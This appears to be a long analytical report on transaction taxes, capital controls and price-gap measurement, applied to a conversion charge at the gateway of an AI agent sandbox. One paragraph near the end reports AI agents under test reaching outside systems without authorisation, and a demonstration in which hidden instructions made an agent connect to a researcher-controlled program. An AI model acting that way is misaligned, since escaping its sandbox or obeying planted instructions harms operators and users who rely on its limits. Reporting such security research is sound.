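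The tax on residents had no significant effect on trading volume or volatility, because the only way to avoid it was to stop trading. It appears to have made prices in Left more accurate, but Huber and colleagues attribute this mainly to one session with unusually inaccurate prices before the tax. In a fourth version, Left taxed its residents while Right taxed all trades on its market. Trading then moved from Right to Left, even though half of the students still paid a tax in Left.

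*The economic consequences of a Tobin tax* (Hanke, Huber and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which compared no tax, a tax in one market and a tax in both. The tax reduced short-term speculation, as its supporters hope, but did not reliably make prices steadier. When only one market was taxed, Huber and colleagues report that its volatility rose if it was small and illiquid and did not change if it was large. Its prices also became less accurate. The later experiment found no significant loss of accuracy from the same kind of tax, though its estimate, based on only 12 sessions, was also in the direction of a loss.

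A sandbox will probably be the small, illiquid market of the two, at least at first. But unlike the taxes in these experiments, a charge at its gateway gives agents that already own credits no reason to trade elsewhere. The three-quarters fall in trading is therefore a better guide to the effect of a tax on every deal between agents than to that of a conversion charge. A conversion charge removes arbitrage and the offers of outsiders who need to convert money to trade, and no experiment described here isolates that loss.

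### Why dealers change the result

A computer simulation of two markets gave nearly the opposite result to the experiments. Westerhoff (2004), in *The effectiveness of Keynes-Tobin transaction taxes when heterogeneous agents can trade*, modelled traders who choose markets and strategies by how profitable they are, with some strategies following price trends and others following value. Taxing one market made prices steadier there and less steady in the other, while applying the same tax to both made prices steadier in both. Westerhoff inferred that if one market's regulators introduce a tax, others are likely to follow. He later published the model with Roberto Dieci.

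If this result applied to agent markets, a tax on every trade inside the sandbox could push unstable trading into the human market, which the designer usually wants to protect. A gateway charge has less of this risk because a speculative agent that holds credits has to pay to leave the sandbox, which gives it a reason to stay.

However, the model leaves out the main danger, which is that the market gets thinner when traders leave. Pellizzari and Westerhoff point out that it assumes a market maker (a dealer who is always ready to trade) with unlimited capacity. They built a new model to find out how much this assumption matters.

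The simulated traders' orders depend, in varying proportions, on the asset's value, its recent price trend and chance. Traders who have been losing money tend to stop trading, and a tax makes losses more likely. Pellizzari and Westerhoff put the same traders in an order-book market, where they trade only with one another through standing offers, and in a dealer market, where they trade with a dealer who always quotes buying and selling prices a fixed distance apart.

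With 2,000 traders, each step of the tax (roughly 0.1 per cent of the price) reduced trading by about 2.7 units in both markets. Volatility averaged about 1.3 per cent a day. Each step lowered it by 0.15 percentage points in the dealer market but only 0.03 in the order-book market.

This happened because the tax mostly drove out traders who had been willing to trade for a small gain. In an order book, their offers lie closest to the current price. Without them, the book has gaps, and a few orders in the same direction can push the price a long way. These larger price moves offset most of the benefit of having fewer speculative orders. In the dealer market, the dealer's quotes filled the gaps.

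Part of the dealer's advantage is built into the model. Her quotes move only after a trade, so fewer trades mean fewer price changes. She also never runs out of money or stops quoting, as real dealers may in a panic. Still, a laboratory experiment with people supports the general finding. *Market microstructure matters when imposing a Tobin tax* (Kirchler, Huber and Kleinlercher, 2011) tested a tax in markets with and without market makers. When only one of two markets was taxed, the taxed market's volatility rose without market makers and fell with them, according to Huber and colleagues. As in the model, the market makers kept liquidity constant.

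In both of Pellizzari and Westerhoff's markets, prices were typically about 5 or 6 per cent away from the asset's value, with or without the tax. The tax discouraged some traders who followed trends, but also some who would have pushed the price back towards value, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who judged the tax by volatility alone would count it as a clear success in the dealer market, where it made prices less volatile but no more accurate.

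Barr and Sellin report that dealers' trading plunged after the Swedish government began taxing it at half the normal rate, and that the government abolished the tax on dealers in April 1990, well before the rest of the tax. The government said small investors needed active dealers. Barr and Sellin found no significant effect of the dealer tax on volatility, but by their account the tax lasted only about 15 months, too short to measure the effect well.

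All this suggests exempting dealers, but exempting them from the gateway charge can defeat it, because the trader with the lowest costs determines how far the two prices can drift apart. One exempt dealer with enough money would keep the prices as close as they would be with no charge. Exempting dealers from a tax on trades inside the sandbox does not cause this problem, so the operator could do that and still charge them at the gateway.

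### A market with a weaker anchor

Charging for conversion at the gateway, though, makes dealers less useful to the sandbox. With free conversion, a dealer who buys hours from agents can sell them outside at the outside price, so she can offer nearly that price inside. With a 1 per cent charge in each direction, she will offer only about 99 per cent of the outside price, the bottom of the no-arbitrage band, unless she expects to resell the hours inside. Outsiders' offers to sell rise to the top of the band. Between those two prices, trade depends on the sandbox's own traders.

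The charge can have a large effect on ordinary orders. In the earlier examples, the inside market has a depth of 10,000 hours and the outside market 90,000. Without a charge, arbitrage spreads an order across both markets, so it takes 100,000 hours to move their common price by 1 per cent. With a charge, the inside market absorbs a small order alone. The table shows how far the inside price has moved after agents sell various amounts and arbitrageurs make every profitable trade.

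| Hours sold inside | No charge | 1% charge | 5% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.5% |

A sale of 5,000 hours moves the inside price ten times as far with a charge as without one. With the charge, the outside price does not move, as intended, but an agent that needs to sell that many hours gets a worse price.

The figures assume that the charge does not make the inside market thinner, but the experiments give reasons to doubt this. Suppose a 1 per cent charge drives away so many traders that a trade of 5,000 hours is enough to move the inside price by 1 per cent. A sale of 100,000 hours then initially lowers the inside price by 20 per cent instead of 10. Arbitrageurs move more hours out of the sandbox to close the larger gap, and the outside price falls by 1.0 per cent, the same as with no charge and the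 original depth. If the depth had not changed, the charge would have reduced that fall to 0.9 per cent. A small charge that halves the sandbox's depth therefore gives the outside market no protection from large orders.

Errors in the inside price also last longer. Suppose that random orders push it up or down by 0.1 per cent every minute. With a 1 per cent charge, arbitrageurs can't profit from pushing it back until it is 1 per cent away from the outside price. If the two prices start level, that takes 100 minutes on average. With a 2 per cent charge, it takes 400 minutes. A price that moves at random takes four times as long to get twice as far, so doubling the charge doubles the typical error but quadruples the time before arbitrage starts to correct it.

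This calculation assumes that the agents do not know the outside price, but in practice they may be able to look it up. An agent that needs computing time and sees it selling inside for 0.8 per cent less than outside has a reason to buy now, and one with computing time to sell has a reason to wait. Neither has to convert any money, so the charge does not stop them. How well they replace the arbitrageurs depends on how many can change their plans at short notice and on whether a reliable outside price exists. Computing time has a large gap between advertised and completed prices, so agents could easily disagree by more than 1 per cent about the outside price.

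## Measuring whether the link has loosened

Conversions through a gateway can fall while arbitrage between the two markets continues. Suppose a gateway converts $10 million a day, and the figure drops to $4 million after its operator introduces a 1 per cent charge. The other $6 million may be crossing by a cheaper route, or the largest traders may have started to keep balances in both currencies. The gateway's records would look the same if the traders had given up, so the drop alone does not show that the charge has loosened the link.

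Prices are a better guide. A trader who finds a cheap way around the charge will use it to close price gaps, and the gaps shrink whether or not anyone records how her money crossed. The usual measure is the cross-market premium, the percentage by which the price of an asset in one market exceeds the price of the same asset in another. For a sandbox,

premium = 100 × (inside price / outside price − 1),

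with the inside price converted into dollars at the gateway's rate before any charge. If an H100 hour costs 2.80 credits inside and $2.74 outside, and one credit is worth one dollar, the premium is 2.2 per cent. A negative premium means that the inside price is lower.

A single reading of the price gap between the two markets proves little, because a gap of 0.1 per cent may mean that arbitrage works well or only that nothing disturbed either price that day. The operator needs to know how large the gap must be before it starts to shrink, and how fast it then shrinks.

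### Finding the band in a series of prices

A threshold autoregressive model estimates both. It predicts the premium from its own previous value ("autoregressive") and uses a different prediction rule when the premium passes a certain level ("threshold"). Obstfeld and Taylor used this type of model for consumer prices, with edges at equal distances on either side of zero. A gateway that charges only on entry or only on exit needs a version with two separate edges. Pasricha (2009), in *Bank Competition and International Financial Integration*, applied such a version to the interest rates that banks in 54 countries charge one another.

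Write x_t for the premium at time t, L for the lower edge of the band and U for the upper one. The rule depends on the previous premium:

- Between L and U, x_t = x_(t−1) + a random amount.
- Above U, x_t − U = ρ × (x_(t−1) − U) + a random amount.
- Below L, the second rule applies with L in place of U, and ρ may take a different value.

Inside the band, the premium has no tendency to return to zero. Outside it, ρ is the fraction of the excess that remains after one period. If ρ is 0.5, arbitrage removes half of the excess each period.

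L and U are not known in advance, so the computer tries many pairs of values. For each pair, it estimates ρ, predicts every premium from the one before, and sums the squared errors. It then keeps the pair with the smallest total. Pasricha's search covers all observed values between the 5th and 95th percentiles and requires at least 5 per cent of the observations to fall in each of the three regions, which is 10 to 12 days in a year of daily data. She uses a shortcut from the econometrician Bruce Hansen. It finds the stronger edge first, holds it fixed while searching for the other, and then refines the first. The method also gives a confidence interval for each edge.

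A short invented series shows the procedure. A burst of demand inside the sandbox lifts the premium to 3 per cent, and the operator records it every hour:

3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0.

Try an upper edge of 1.0. Five readings lie above it, by 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. An hour after each of them, the premium stood at 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 relative to the edge. The best-fitting ρ is the sum of the products of each pair divided by the sum of the squares of the first set, or 2.61 / 5.30, which is 0.49. Arbitrage therefore removes about 51 per cent of the excess each hour. The same calculation for other edges gives these results:

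| Upper edge tried | Excess removed per hour | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no band) | 23% | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.160 |
| 1.0 | 51% | 0.055 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 0.195 |

An upper edge of 1.0 fits best. A model without a band makes arbitrage look less than half as fast, and Obstfeld and Taylor found much the same with their artificial prices. In practice, nine readings after one shock would be too few to support a conclusion, and this series contains no information about the lower edge.

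### Shares that trade in two countries

Some companies' shares trade both at home and abroad, so economists can compare two prices for the same thing. In *International financial integration through the law of one price*, Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen (2009) fitted threshold models to the premium on such shares, measured as the domestic price relative to the foreign one. They found rapid arbitrage and narrow bands, which were narrowest for the most liquid shares. They also found that capital controls separated the domestic market from the foreign one, and that the premium varied with how strict the controls were.

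Controls on inflows make the premium negative, and controls on outflows make it positive. The one-way gateway charges worked out earlier shift the band in the same directions for the same reason.

This is good evidence against the claim that people always evade capital controls. If evasion were free, the premium would stay in the same narrow band with or without the rules. *Crises, capital controls, and financial integration* (Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen, 2008) makes this argument, and another version of the paper adds that controls affect the premium "in a sustainable way". The lasting effect matters because avoidance took time to develop in both Chile and Sweden, so a test in the first few months could miss it.

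Evasion can also coexist with a large premium. During its 2001–02 financial crisis, Argentina restricted how people could take money out of the country. *Cross-Border Trading as a Mechanism for Capital Flight* describes a legal way around the rules. An investor bought shares in Buenos Aires with pesos, exchanged the shares for depositary receipts, sold the receipts in New York for dollars and put the dollars in an American bank. The receipts traded at discounts of up to 60 per cent, so at the worst moment she received about $40 for every $100 worth of pesos. Someone watching only bank transfers would have seen much less of this money leave, but the premium showed that the route existed and was very expensive.

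Argentine share prices also rose steeply while depositors could not freely withdraw their savings. *The price of inconvertible deposits* (2017) interprets the boom as what depositors were willing to pay to get their money out of the banks. If prices inside a sandbox rise after its operator restricts withdrawals, the rise may have the same explanation and is not necessarily a sign of confidence.

Part of the Argentine discount reflected the cost of getting around the controls, but investors also correctly expected a 40 per cent devaluation, so they stood to lose heavily by keeping their pesos too. Prices in a sandbox could be misread in the same way. If the gateway stops redeeming credits and people value each credit at $0.80, an H100 hour worth $2.74 will cost about 3.43 credits. At the official rate of one credit to the dollar, that is a 25 per cent premium, even if arbitrage costs nothing.

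According to the 2008 paper, crises make the premium more volatile and push domestic prices down. Controls on outflows push domestic prices up, and governments often introduce these controls during a crisis. An average premium near zero could therefore result from two large effects that cancel out.

Cross-listed shares are also easier to police than most other ways of moving money abroad. In Chile, the custodian bank reported each conversion of receipts into shares to the central bank, but nobody had a comparable record of overstated invoices. A premium on shares shows that the rules hampered arbitrage in those shares, but money may have crossed the border more cheaply by other routes.

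### Chile's depositary receipts

Chile's deposit rule covered secondary purchases of depositary receipts only from July 1995 to August 1998, so its effect can be tested against known dates. *Returns on ADRs and Arbitrage in Emerging Markets* (Rabinovitch, Silva and Susmel, 2003) compares 14 Chilean companies with six from Argentina, which had no such controls in that period. Both countries' exchanges kept nearly the same hours as New York's, so each share's home price and New York price were available at the same time.

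If a Chilean share was cheaper in Santiago than its receipt was in New York, a trader brought dollars into Chile, exchanged them for pesos, bought the share, paid the custodian bank to turn it into a receipt and sold the receipt in New York. If the receipt was cheaper, she did the reverse and needed the central bank's approval to turn her pesos back into dollars. Approval could take up to seven days in either case, and the price gap could close or the exchange rate could change while she waited.

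Rabinovitch and colleagues estimated that arbitrage began when the gap reached an average threshold of 1.37 per cent in Chile and 1.14 per cent in Argentina. Above these thresholds, about 31 per cent of the gap in Chile and 42 per cent in Argentina reversed the next day. Liquidity explained the difference in thresholds at least as well as Chile's controls did. A share that traded on ten more days in every hundred had a threshold about 0.6 percentage points lower. After allowing for this, Chile's thresholds were still 0.28 points higher, with a standard error of 0.24, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. With only 20 companies in the sample, it could also be as large as 0.7 points.

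The following averages come from the study's figures for individual companies, split at September 1998. The study's text gives a wider Chilean band for the later period, 1.93 per cent, which these figures do not support.

| Country | Edge before | Edge after | Daily reversal before | Daily reversal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1.64% | 1.65% | 38% | 30% |
| Argentina | 1.33% | 1.32% | 50% | 42% |

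Ending the deposit seems to have made no difference. The edges of the band stayed where they were, and arbitrage slowed by the same amount in both countries. The Chilean average hides large changes in individual companies' bands, which widened for seven, narrowed for six and stayed the same for one. Trading also thinned in both countries after 1998, which may have offset any benefit from ending the controls. Rabinovitch and colleagues conclude that liquidity possibly mattered more than the controls, and suggest that arbitrageurs may have found ways around the rules.

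That conclusion conflicts with the findings of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, but the Chilean test had little chance of detecting the deposit's effect because it used daily returns, the percentage changes in the two prices, instead of the prices themselves. If a share always costs 2 per cent less in Santiago than in New York, and both prices rise by 1 per cent, the returns are identical and do not show the discount.

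The test also assumed that the upper and lower edges were equally far from zero. At 6 per cent interest, the deposit cost about 2.6 per cent and applied only to money coming in. If arbitrage otherwise cost about 1.4 per cent, the deposit should have moved the lower edge from −1.4 to about −4 and left the upper edge unchanged. The earlier period also combines the three years when receipts were subject to deposits with the years before July 1995, when they were not.

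Thin trading may also have distorted the speeds. The researchers recorded a return of zero on days when a share did not trade. Suppose good news raises the receipt by 3 per cent on Monday, but nobody trades the share in Santiago until Tuesday, when it also rises by 3 per cent. The data would show a gap that opened on Monday and closed on Tuesday, as if through arbitrage, when the gap appeared only because the share did not trade on Monday.

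### What a sandbox operator should record

These problems suggest the following checklist:

1. Choose things that are identical on both sides. For computing time, this means the same chip, the same number of hours, the same start time and the same location. A token that trades only inside the sandbox has no outside price to compare.
2. Follow several assets. If the sandbox constantly imports computing time, its price will reveal nothing about the lower edge, so include something that agents also sell to people outside.
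3. Record the best offers to buy and sell, the quantities on offer and the completed deals, with the same clock on both sides. The difference between two midpoints is not the profit that a trader could have made.
4. Take readings more often than arbitrage closes gaps. If half of the excess disappears every minute, hourly readings will miss almost everything. One reading a second for ten assets is 864,000 a day, which costs little to store.
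5. Begin before announcing the charge. Swedish futures traders withdrew before the tax on debt took effect, so a baseline from the final weeks would have been too low.
6. Continue the baseline until the premium has left its usual range many times in both directions. A dozen separate episodes on each side is a reasonable rule of thumb. Sixty readings after one shock count as one episode.
7. Follow a comparison pair that the charge does not affect, such as the same chip on two outside markets. Argentina served this purpose in the Chilean study.
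8. Look for anyone who exchanges credits for dollars outside the gateway, and record their price. It shows what the cheapest alternative costs.

The comparison pair matters because premiums change for many reasons. Pasricha found that the link between countries' interbank markets fluctuated from year to year much more than the legal restrictions did, even in rich countries. Capital controls explained only a small part of the gaps, while a lack of competition among banks was strongly associated with them. If one of a sandbox's three arbitrageurs closes down the week the charge begins, the operator could easily attribute the resulting change in the premium to the charge.

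Price gaps also depend on market mood. *Understanding the ADR premium under market segmentation* (Stigler, Shah and Patnaik, 2010) combined the premiums on Indian companies' receipts into an index, so that events at single companies largely averaged out. The index still moved with the general level of American and Indian share prices. An operator could build a similar index but should also keep the separate series, since an average can hide changes in opposite directions, as it did in Chile.

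### Telling the causes of a larger gap apart

A larger premium after the charge begins can have at least four causes, and only the first is the direct effect of a charge in both directions.

| Cause | Edges of the band | Speed outside the band | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider band | Further apart | Unchanged | Large gaps settle at a higher level |
| Slower arbitrage | Unchanged | Lower | Large gaps last longer but return to the old level |
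| Shift in the average gap | Both move the same way, or neither moves | Unchanged | The premium centres on a new value |
| Uninformative prices | Unreliable | Unreliable | Few deals, tiny quantities on offer |

A wider band and slower arbitrage look alike at first. The next table continues the invented example, where the band's edge was 1 per cent and arbitrage removed half of the excess each hour. In the second row the edge moves to 2 per cent, and in the third it stays at 1 per cent but arbitrage removes only a fifth of the excess per hour.

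| | At the shock | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Wider band | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Slower arbitrage | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The operator could not tell the two cases apart after three hours but could easily do so after ten. Pasricha combines five measures into one index: the width of the band, the share of observations outside it, the typical size of gaps above it, the typical size of gaps below it, and how long runs outside it last. The index is useful for ranking countries, but it falls in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A sandbox operator should keep the five measures separate.

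If the average premium shifts, the next step is to compare assets. A similar rise in the premium on everything priced in credits suggests that people value the credit itself less. A rise in the premium on computing time alone suggests a steady flow of imports, or a difference in quality that the operator has overlooked. A one-way charge can also shift the average, as controls on inflows did for cross-listed shares, but it moves only one edge of the premium's range.

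An operator also cannot tell from the premium which of the two prices moved. Suppose a fault lowers the inside price by 10 per cent, and arbitrage then shrinks the gap to 1 per cent. The premium would be about the same whether the inside price had recovered most of its fall or the outside price had dropped. An operator who wants to protect the outside market therefore has to measure how far the outside price moves in the minutes after each large disturbance inside, and compare this with the baseline.

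Uninformative prices are the hardest case because they can make the link look looser or tighter than it is. If nobody has traded inside for three hours and the outside price falls by 10 per cent, the premium on the last recorded deal rises from zero to 11 per cent, although no buyer would still pay the old price. An agent that copies outside prices into its own offers has the opposite effect, keeping the premium near zero even if it would sell only a few minutes of computing time at that price. The operator can check by regularly buying and selling modest amounts in both markets and recording the prices it gets.

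## Designing a charge for an AI agent sandbox

In late 2026, AI agents already pay one another, mostly in digital dollars. Agents that use dollars have no separate currency to convert, so a new sandbox that charged for conversion at its gateway would have to compete with payments that avoid the charge.

### How agents pay

The most widely used payment method for agents is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* explains that when an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with a code meaning "payment required". The agent sends the money over a blockchain within milliseconds and receives the service. The money is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token) that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count by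 the crypto firm Keyrock in which USDC accounted for 98.6 per cent of agent payments.

A developer loads a wallet with USDC, and the agent spends it without asking anyone to approve each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents. Cards are too expensive for such payments because the minimum card fee is 30 cents, according to OpenZeppelin. Processing a payment on a blockchain like Base can cost less than a cent, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

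The total amounts are small, and estimates differ widely. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?* counts about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, and Keyrock counts $73 million in 176 million agent payments over one year. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives only $15 million for x402 after adjustments. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and blockchains. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that the number of payments does not measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high number can easily manufacture one.

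People who convert USDC into money in a bank account pay whatever their exchange or bank charges. These fees pay for a service, and no provider appears to set them to keep two markets apart. Many AI companies also sell prepaid credits for their own services. These credits are closer to a separate currency, but customers can usually spend them only with the company that issued them and cannot change them back into money.

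With payments this small, it matters greatly whether a charge applies to each payment or to the money that funds them. A wallet holding $20 can fund 500 payments of four cents. A 1 per cent conversion charge on the $20 costs 20 cents, while a fee of a tenth of a cent on each payment costs 50 cents in total, or 2.5 per cent.

### Proposals to tax or slow agents

Most published proposals would tax what agents do, whether or not any money crosses a boundary. Slesinsky (2023), in *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, suggested a small tax on each request to a language model, "somewhat like a Tobin tax", to discourage people from leaving models running in a loop. Tomašev and colleagues propose micro-taxes on agents' dealings and a charge for adding repetitive data to a shared database, because such data makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else.

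Brookings' *Future tax policy* considers a fee per thousand words or images that an AI system generates. It argues that only final users should pay the fee, because a tax on sales between businesses builds up along the supply chain. If five agents buy from one another in turn and each sale is taxed at 1 per cent, the last buyer's price includes about 5 per cent in tax. A conversion charge avoids this build-up if all five agents trade in credits.

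Another approach is to slow transactions down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), proposes compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, so that people and other agents have time to respond.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a deliberate charge at the boundary of an agent market. In the closest experiment, *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) taxed transactions inside a simulated market where seven agents, some honest and some exploitative, offered one another deals. Raising the tax from zero to 30 per cent cut the agents' total benefit by 47 per cent, partly because the simulation subtracts the tax from their payoffs. The expected share of harmful deals rose slightly, from 29 to 31 per cent. The agents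 followed fixed rules, so the simulation cannot show whether a tax would deter agents that can change their strategies. It also had no second market, so it provides no evidence on price linkage.

### One sandbox, five charges

With no test to rely on, a designer has to work from the arithmetic. Take the sandbox from the earlier examples, where one credit exchanges for one dollar and an H100 hour costs $2.74 outside. It takes 10,000 hours to move the inside price by 1 per cent and 90,000 to move the outside price as much. Traders' other costs, such as software and the risk that prices change during a trade, come to 0.2 per cent. On a typical day, random orders push the inside price about 0.5 per cent away from the outside price, and about once a month something pushes it 3 per cent away. (Apart from the rental price, these figures are invented.)

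The operator is considering five charges:

- 0.1 per cent on every conversion, in either direction.
- 1 per cent on the same basis.
- 5 per cent on the same basis.
- A returnable deposit of $25 for every $100 of credits bought, held for a year without interest. If interest is 4 per cent, this costs the buyer $1.
- A two-rate charge, which is 0.1 per cent while the price gap is below 3 per cent. On larger gaps, anyone converting in the direction that arbitrage requires also pays twice the excess over 3 per cent. With a 10 per cent gap, she pays 14.1 per cent.

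The table shows what happens when the inside price crashes. The outside price falls by a tenth of whatever part of the crash exceeds the traders' total cost. The last column shows how much a trader who can bypass the gateway for free could earn by closing the price gap that other traders leave.

| Charge | Crashes that stay inside | Outside fall after a 10% crash | Outside fall after a 50% crash | Yearly cost of cashing out $200 a week | Profit from a free route after a 10% crash |
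|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.0% | $0 | None |
| 0.1% | Up to 0.3% | 1.0% | 5.0% | $10 | $1 |
| 1% | Up to 1.2% | 0.9% | 4.9% | $104 | $120 |
| 5% | Up to 5.2% | 0.5% | 4.5% | $520 | $3,100 |
| Deposit | Up to 1.2% | 0.9% | 4.9% | $0 | $120 |
| Two-rate | Up to 0.3%, and above 5.7% | None at first, then up to 0.5% | None at first, then up to 0.5% | $10 in calm weeks | $11,800 |

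The figures for a 50 per cent crash are rough, because price impact is unlikely to stay proportional over such a large move.

The 0.1 per cent charge does almost nothing, since traders' other costs are already twice as high. A 1 per cent charge keeps everyday disturbances inside the sandbox but not the monthly one. A 5 per cent charge contains both, but many agents could not afford it. An agent that earns $200 a week and spends $180 of it on supplies from outside has to convert all $200, so the 5 per cent charge takes $10, or half its profit.

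After a crash, the deposit works like the 1 per cent charge. Cashing out is free, and the deposit also serves as security against fraud. But the deposit has no effect when the inside price rises, because traders then bring in hours and take out money.

Only the two-rate charge stops a large crash inside the sandbox from reaching the outside market, and only for a time. While the gap between the inside and outside prices is above 5.7 per cent, arbitrage costs more than it earns. Once buyers inside the sandbox have narrowed the gap to that level, arbitrage resumes and the outside price falls by about 0.5 per cent. A 3 per cent crash reaches the outside market almost in full. The surcharge can also fall on people who are not arbitraging. If the inside price jumps 10 per cent above the outside price, the surcharge applies to money leaving the sandbox, and someone cashing out $200 that week pays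 $28 instead of 20 cents. The two-rate charge offers the largest reward for evasion, because evaders face no competition from people who pay it.

An operator who mainly fears crashes inside the sandbox should probably start with a charge of 1 per cent on entry and nothing on exit. The entry charge falls on the arbitrage that would spread a crash to the outside market, while agents' owners can withdraw their earnings for free. This design doesn't protect against a burst of faulty buying, which would raise the inside price and let traders spread the rise to the outside market without paying a charge.

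### Routes around the gateway

Two owners with accounts on both sides can avoid an entry charge by trading with each other. Suppose Ana has 10,000 credits and wants dollars, while Ben has dollars and wants 10,000 credits. At the gateway, Ana would receive $10,000 and Ben would pay $10,101. Instead, Ben sends Ana $10,050 through a bank, and her agent transfers the credits to his. Both are about $50 better off. Such deals need people who want to convert in opposite directions. There may well be such people in a crash, when nervous owners want to leave and arbitrageurs want credits to buy cheap hours.

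To counter this, the operator can link every account to a verified owner, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend for other reasons, and charge 1 per cent on transfers between different owners when nothing is being bought. Ana and Ben may then pretend that the credits were payment for a data file. The operator would have to judge whether prices are plausible, and would sometimes be wrong. If agents made a million honest payments a day and the operator wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it could receive up to 1,000 complaints a day.

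Customers can also bring value into the sandbox by paying in kind. A customer who needs credits can rent computing time outside and sell it inside, which saves her money as long as the inside price is less than 1 per cent below the outside price. If many customers do this, the inside price will settle near the bottom of the band. If it falls any further, they will keep their hours outside, which lowers the outside price even though nobody has converted any money. The operator can also charge 1 per cent on hours entering the sandbox, but this makes it more expensive to relieve a shortage. To extend the charge to everything customers might bring in, the operator would also have to value each item. Charging only for things that are easy to resell, such as standard chip hours, is a reasonable compromise.

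Traders could avoid the entry charge even on assets that cannot leave the sandbox, such as the income-sharing tokens described earlier. An outside firm could buy a large number of these tokens, keep them in its own account and sell receipts for them in dollars. Buyers could then trade the receipts outside the sandbox without paying the charge. The operator could copy Britain's triple-rate charge on depositary receipts, but this would again do little to stop frequent traders, and it would also fall on honest funds that hold tokens for small investors.

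A dealer could avoid even that charge by selling contracts that pay out when the token's price rises, without holding any tokens for the customer. Such contracts need a reliable reference price, so the operator could make them harder to write by restricting access to its price data, but agents inside the sandbox would then have less information too. Otherwise, limiting these contracts depends on regulators in the countries where the dealers work.

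The simplest way to avoid the charge is to enter through a rival sandbox with a free gateway. People do not have to move their business there if they can swap its credits for those of the sandbox they use at a cost of 0.1 per cent. The cheapest route determines how far prices inside the sandbox can differ from those outside. An operator could charge 1 per cent on swaps with any sandbox whose gateway charges less, but this would cut its agents off from useful services there. Operators could instead agree on a minimum charge, though each would gain customers by secretly offering discounts.

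Agents already trade in USDC without paying an entry charge. To attract customers, a sandbox that charges 1 per cent on the money they bring in has to offer something worth more than the charge, such as verified trading partners or compensation for fraud.

In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation, so the gateway may not be the only way out of the sandbox. Someone outside can also trick an agent into connecting to them. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from a program the researchers controlled. The recommended defence is to let agents connect only to approved services, but then they cannot use a new supplier until somebody approves it.

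### Faster evasion and better records

American institutions took about three years to escape most of Sweden's tax on share trading. Software could avoid a charge much faster. In late 2025, the median new wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit, according to Grigera Naón. By the third quarter of 2026, the wait was 18 minutes. The drop suggests how quickly developers could move agents to a cheaper route once one exists, though it isn't evidence of evasion.

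Agents can also profit from smaller savings than people can. If an agent spends one cent on computing to find a route that avoids the 1 per cent charge, it gains on any conversion above $1. A person who needs half an hour to find the same route, and values that time at $10, gains only on conversions above $1,000. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents to negotiate ever faster, much as it sped up share-trading programs. Fast agents that trade on tiny gaps would lower traders' other costs below the 0.2 per cent assumed here, so the charge would be almost the only thing keeping the two prices apart.

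Many agents may also respond to the same price gap at once and overcorrect it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a seller's small price cut makes large numbers of shopping agents switch to that seller together. After a 2 per cent crash with a 1 per cent charge, buying 7,200 hours inside and selling them outside would bring the gap down to 1.2 per cent. If 50 agents each trade that amount before seeing what the others have done, they move 360,000 hours, which raises the inside price by 36 per cent and lowers the outside price by 4 per cent. The operator could prevent most of this by requiring orders to expire once the price passes a stated limit.

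The operator's main advantage over Sweden is a programmable ledger, which can record every transfer inside the sandbox and collect the charge automatically, whoever arranged the deal. Sweden depended on its brokers to collect its tax. Tomašev and colleagues propose an append-only ledger, whose past entries nobody can alter. The operator could also use it to trace a suspicious transfer back through a chain of agents.

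The public records of agent payments show the limits of this advantage. Anyone can see x402 payments on the blockchain, yet analysts disagree about the total by a factor of about five, because a record of a transfer does not show the reason for it. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found that about nine tenths of the money on one agent-payment system had nothing to do with agents. Most of it passed through a single program connected with moving USDC between blockchains. The ledger also omits anything that happens outside it, so it would show that Ana gave Ben 10,000 credits but not his bank transfer.

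The ledger should make evasion inside the sandbox harder than it was in Sweden, but agents will probably find ways to avoid the charge outside it faster than Swedish investors did. An operator that controls only its own ledger should expect a charge to weaken within months.

### Losses that spread without a conversion

Even if nobody could evade the charge, the sandbox could still affect outside markets through several channels. The simplest is news, since outside suppliers may cut their prices as soon as they see the price inside the sandbox fall. If the operator knows that a fault caused the fall, it can limit the damage by quickly saying so, provided that people believe it.

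A shared AI model can affect both markets at once. Suppose agents in the sandbox and companies outside use the same model to value computing time, and an update makes its valuations 10 per cent too low. Prices fall together in both markets, so no gap opens and there is no arbitrage for the charge to stop. The premium the operator measures also stays normal. A better defence is to introduce updates gradually and keep most agents from depending on the same model.

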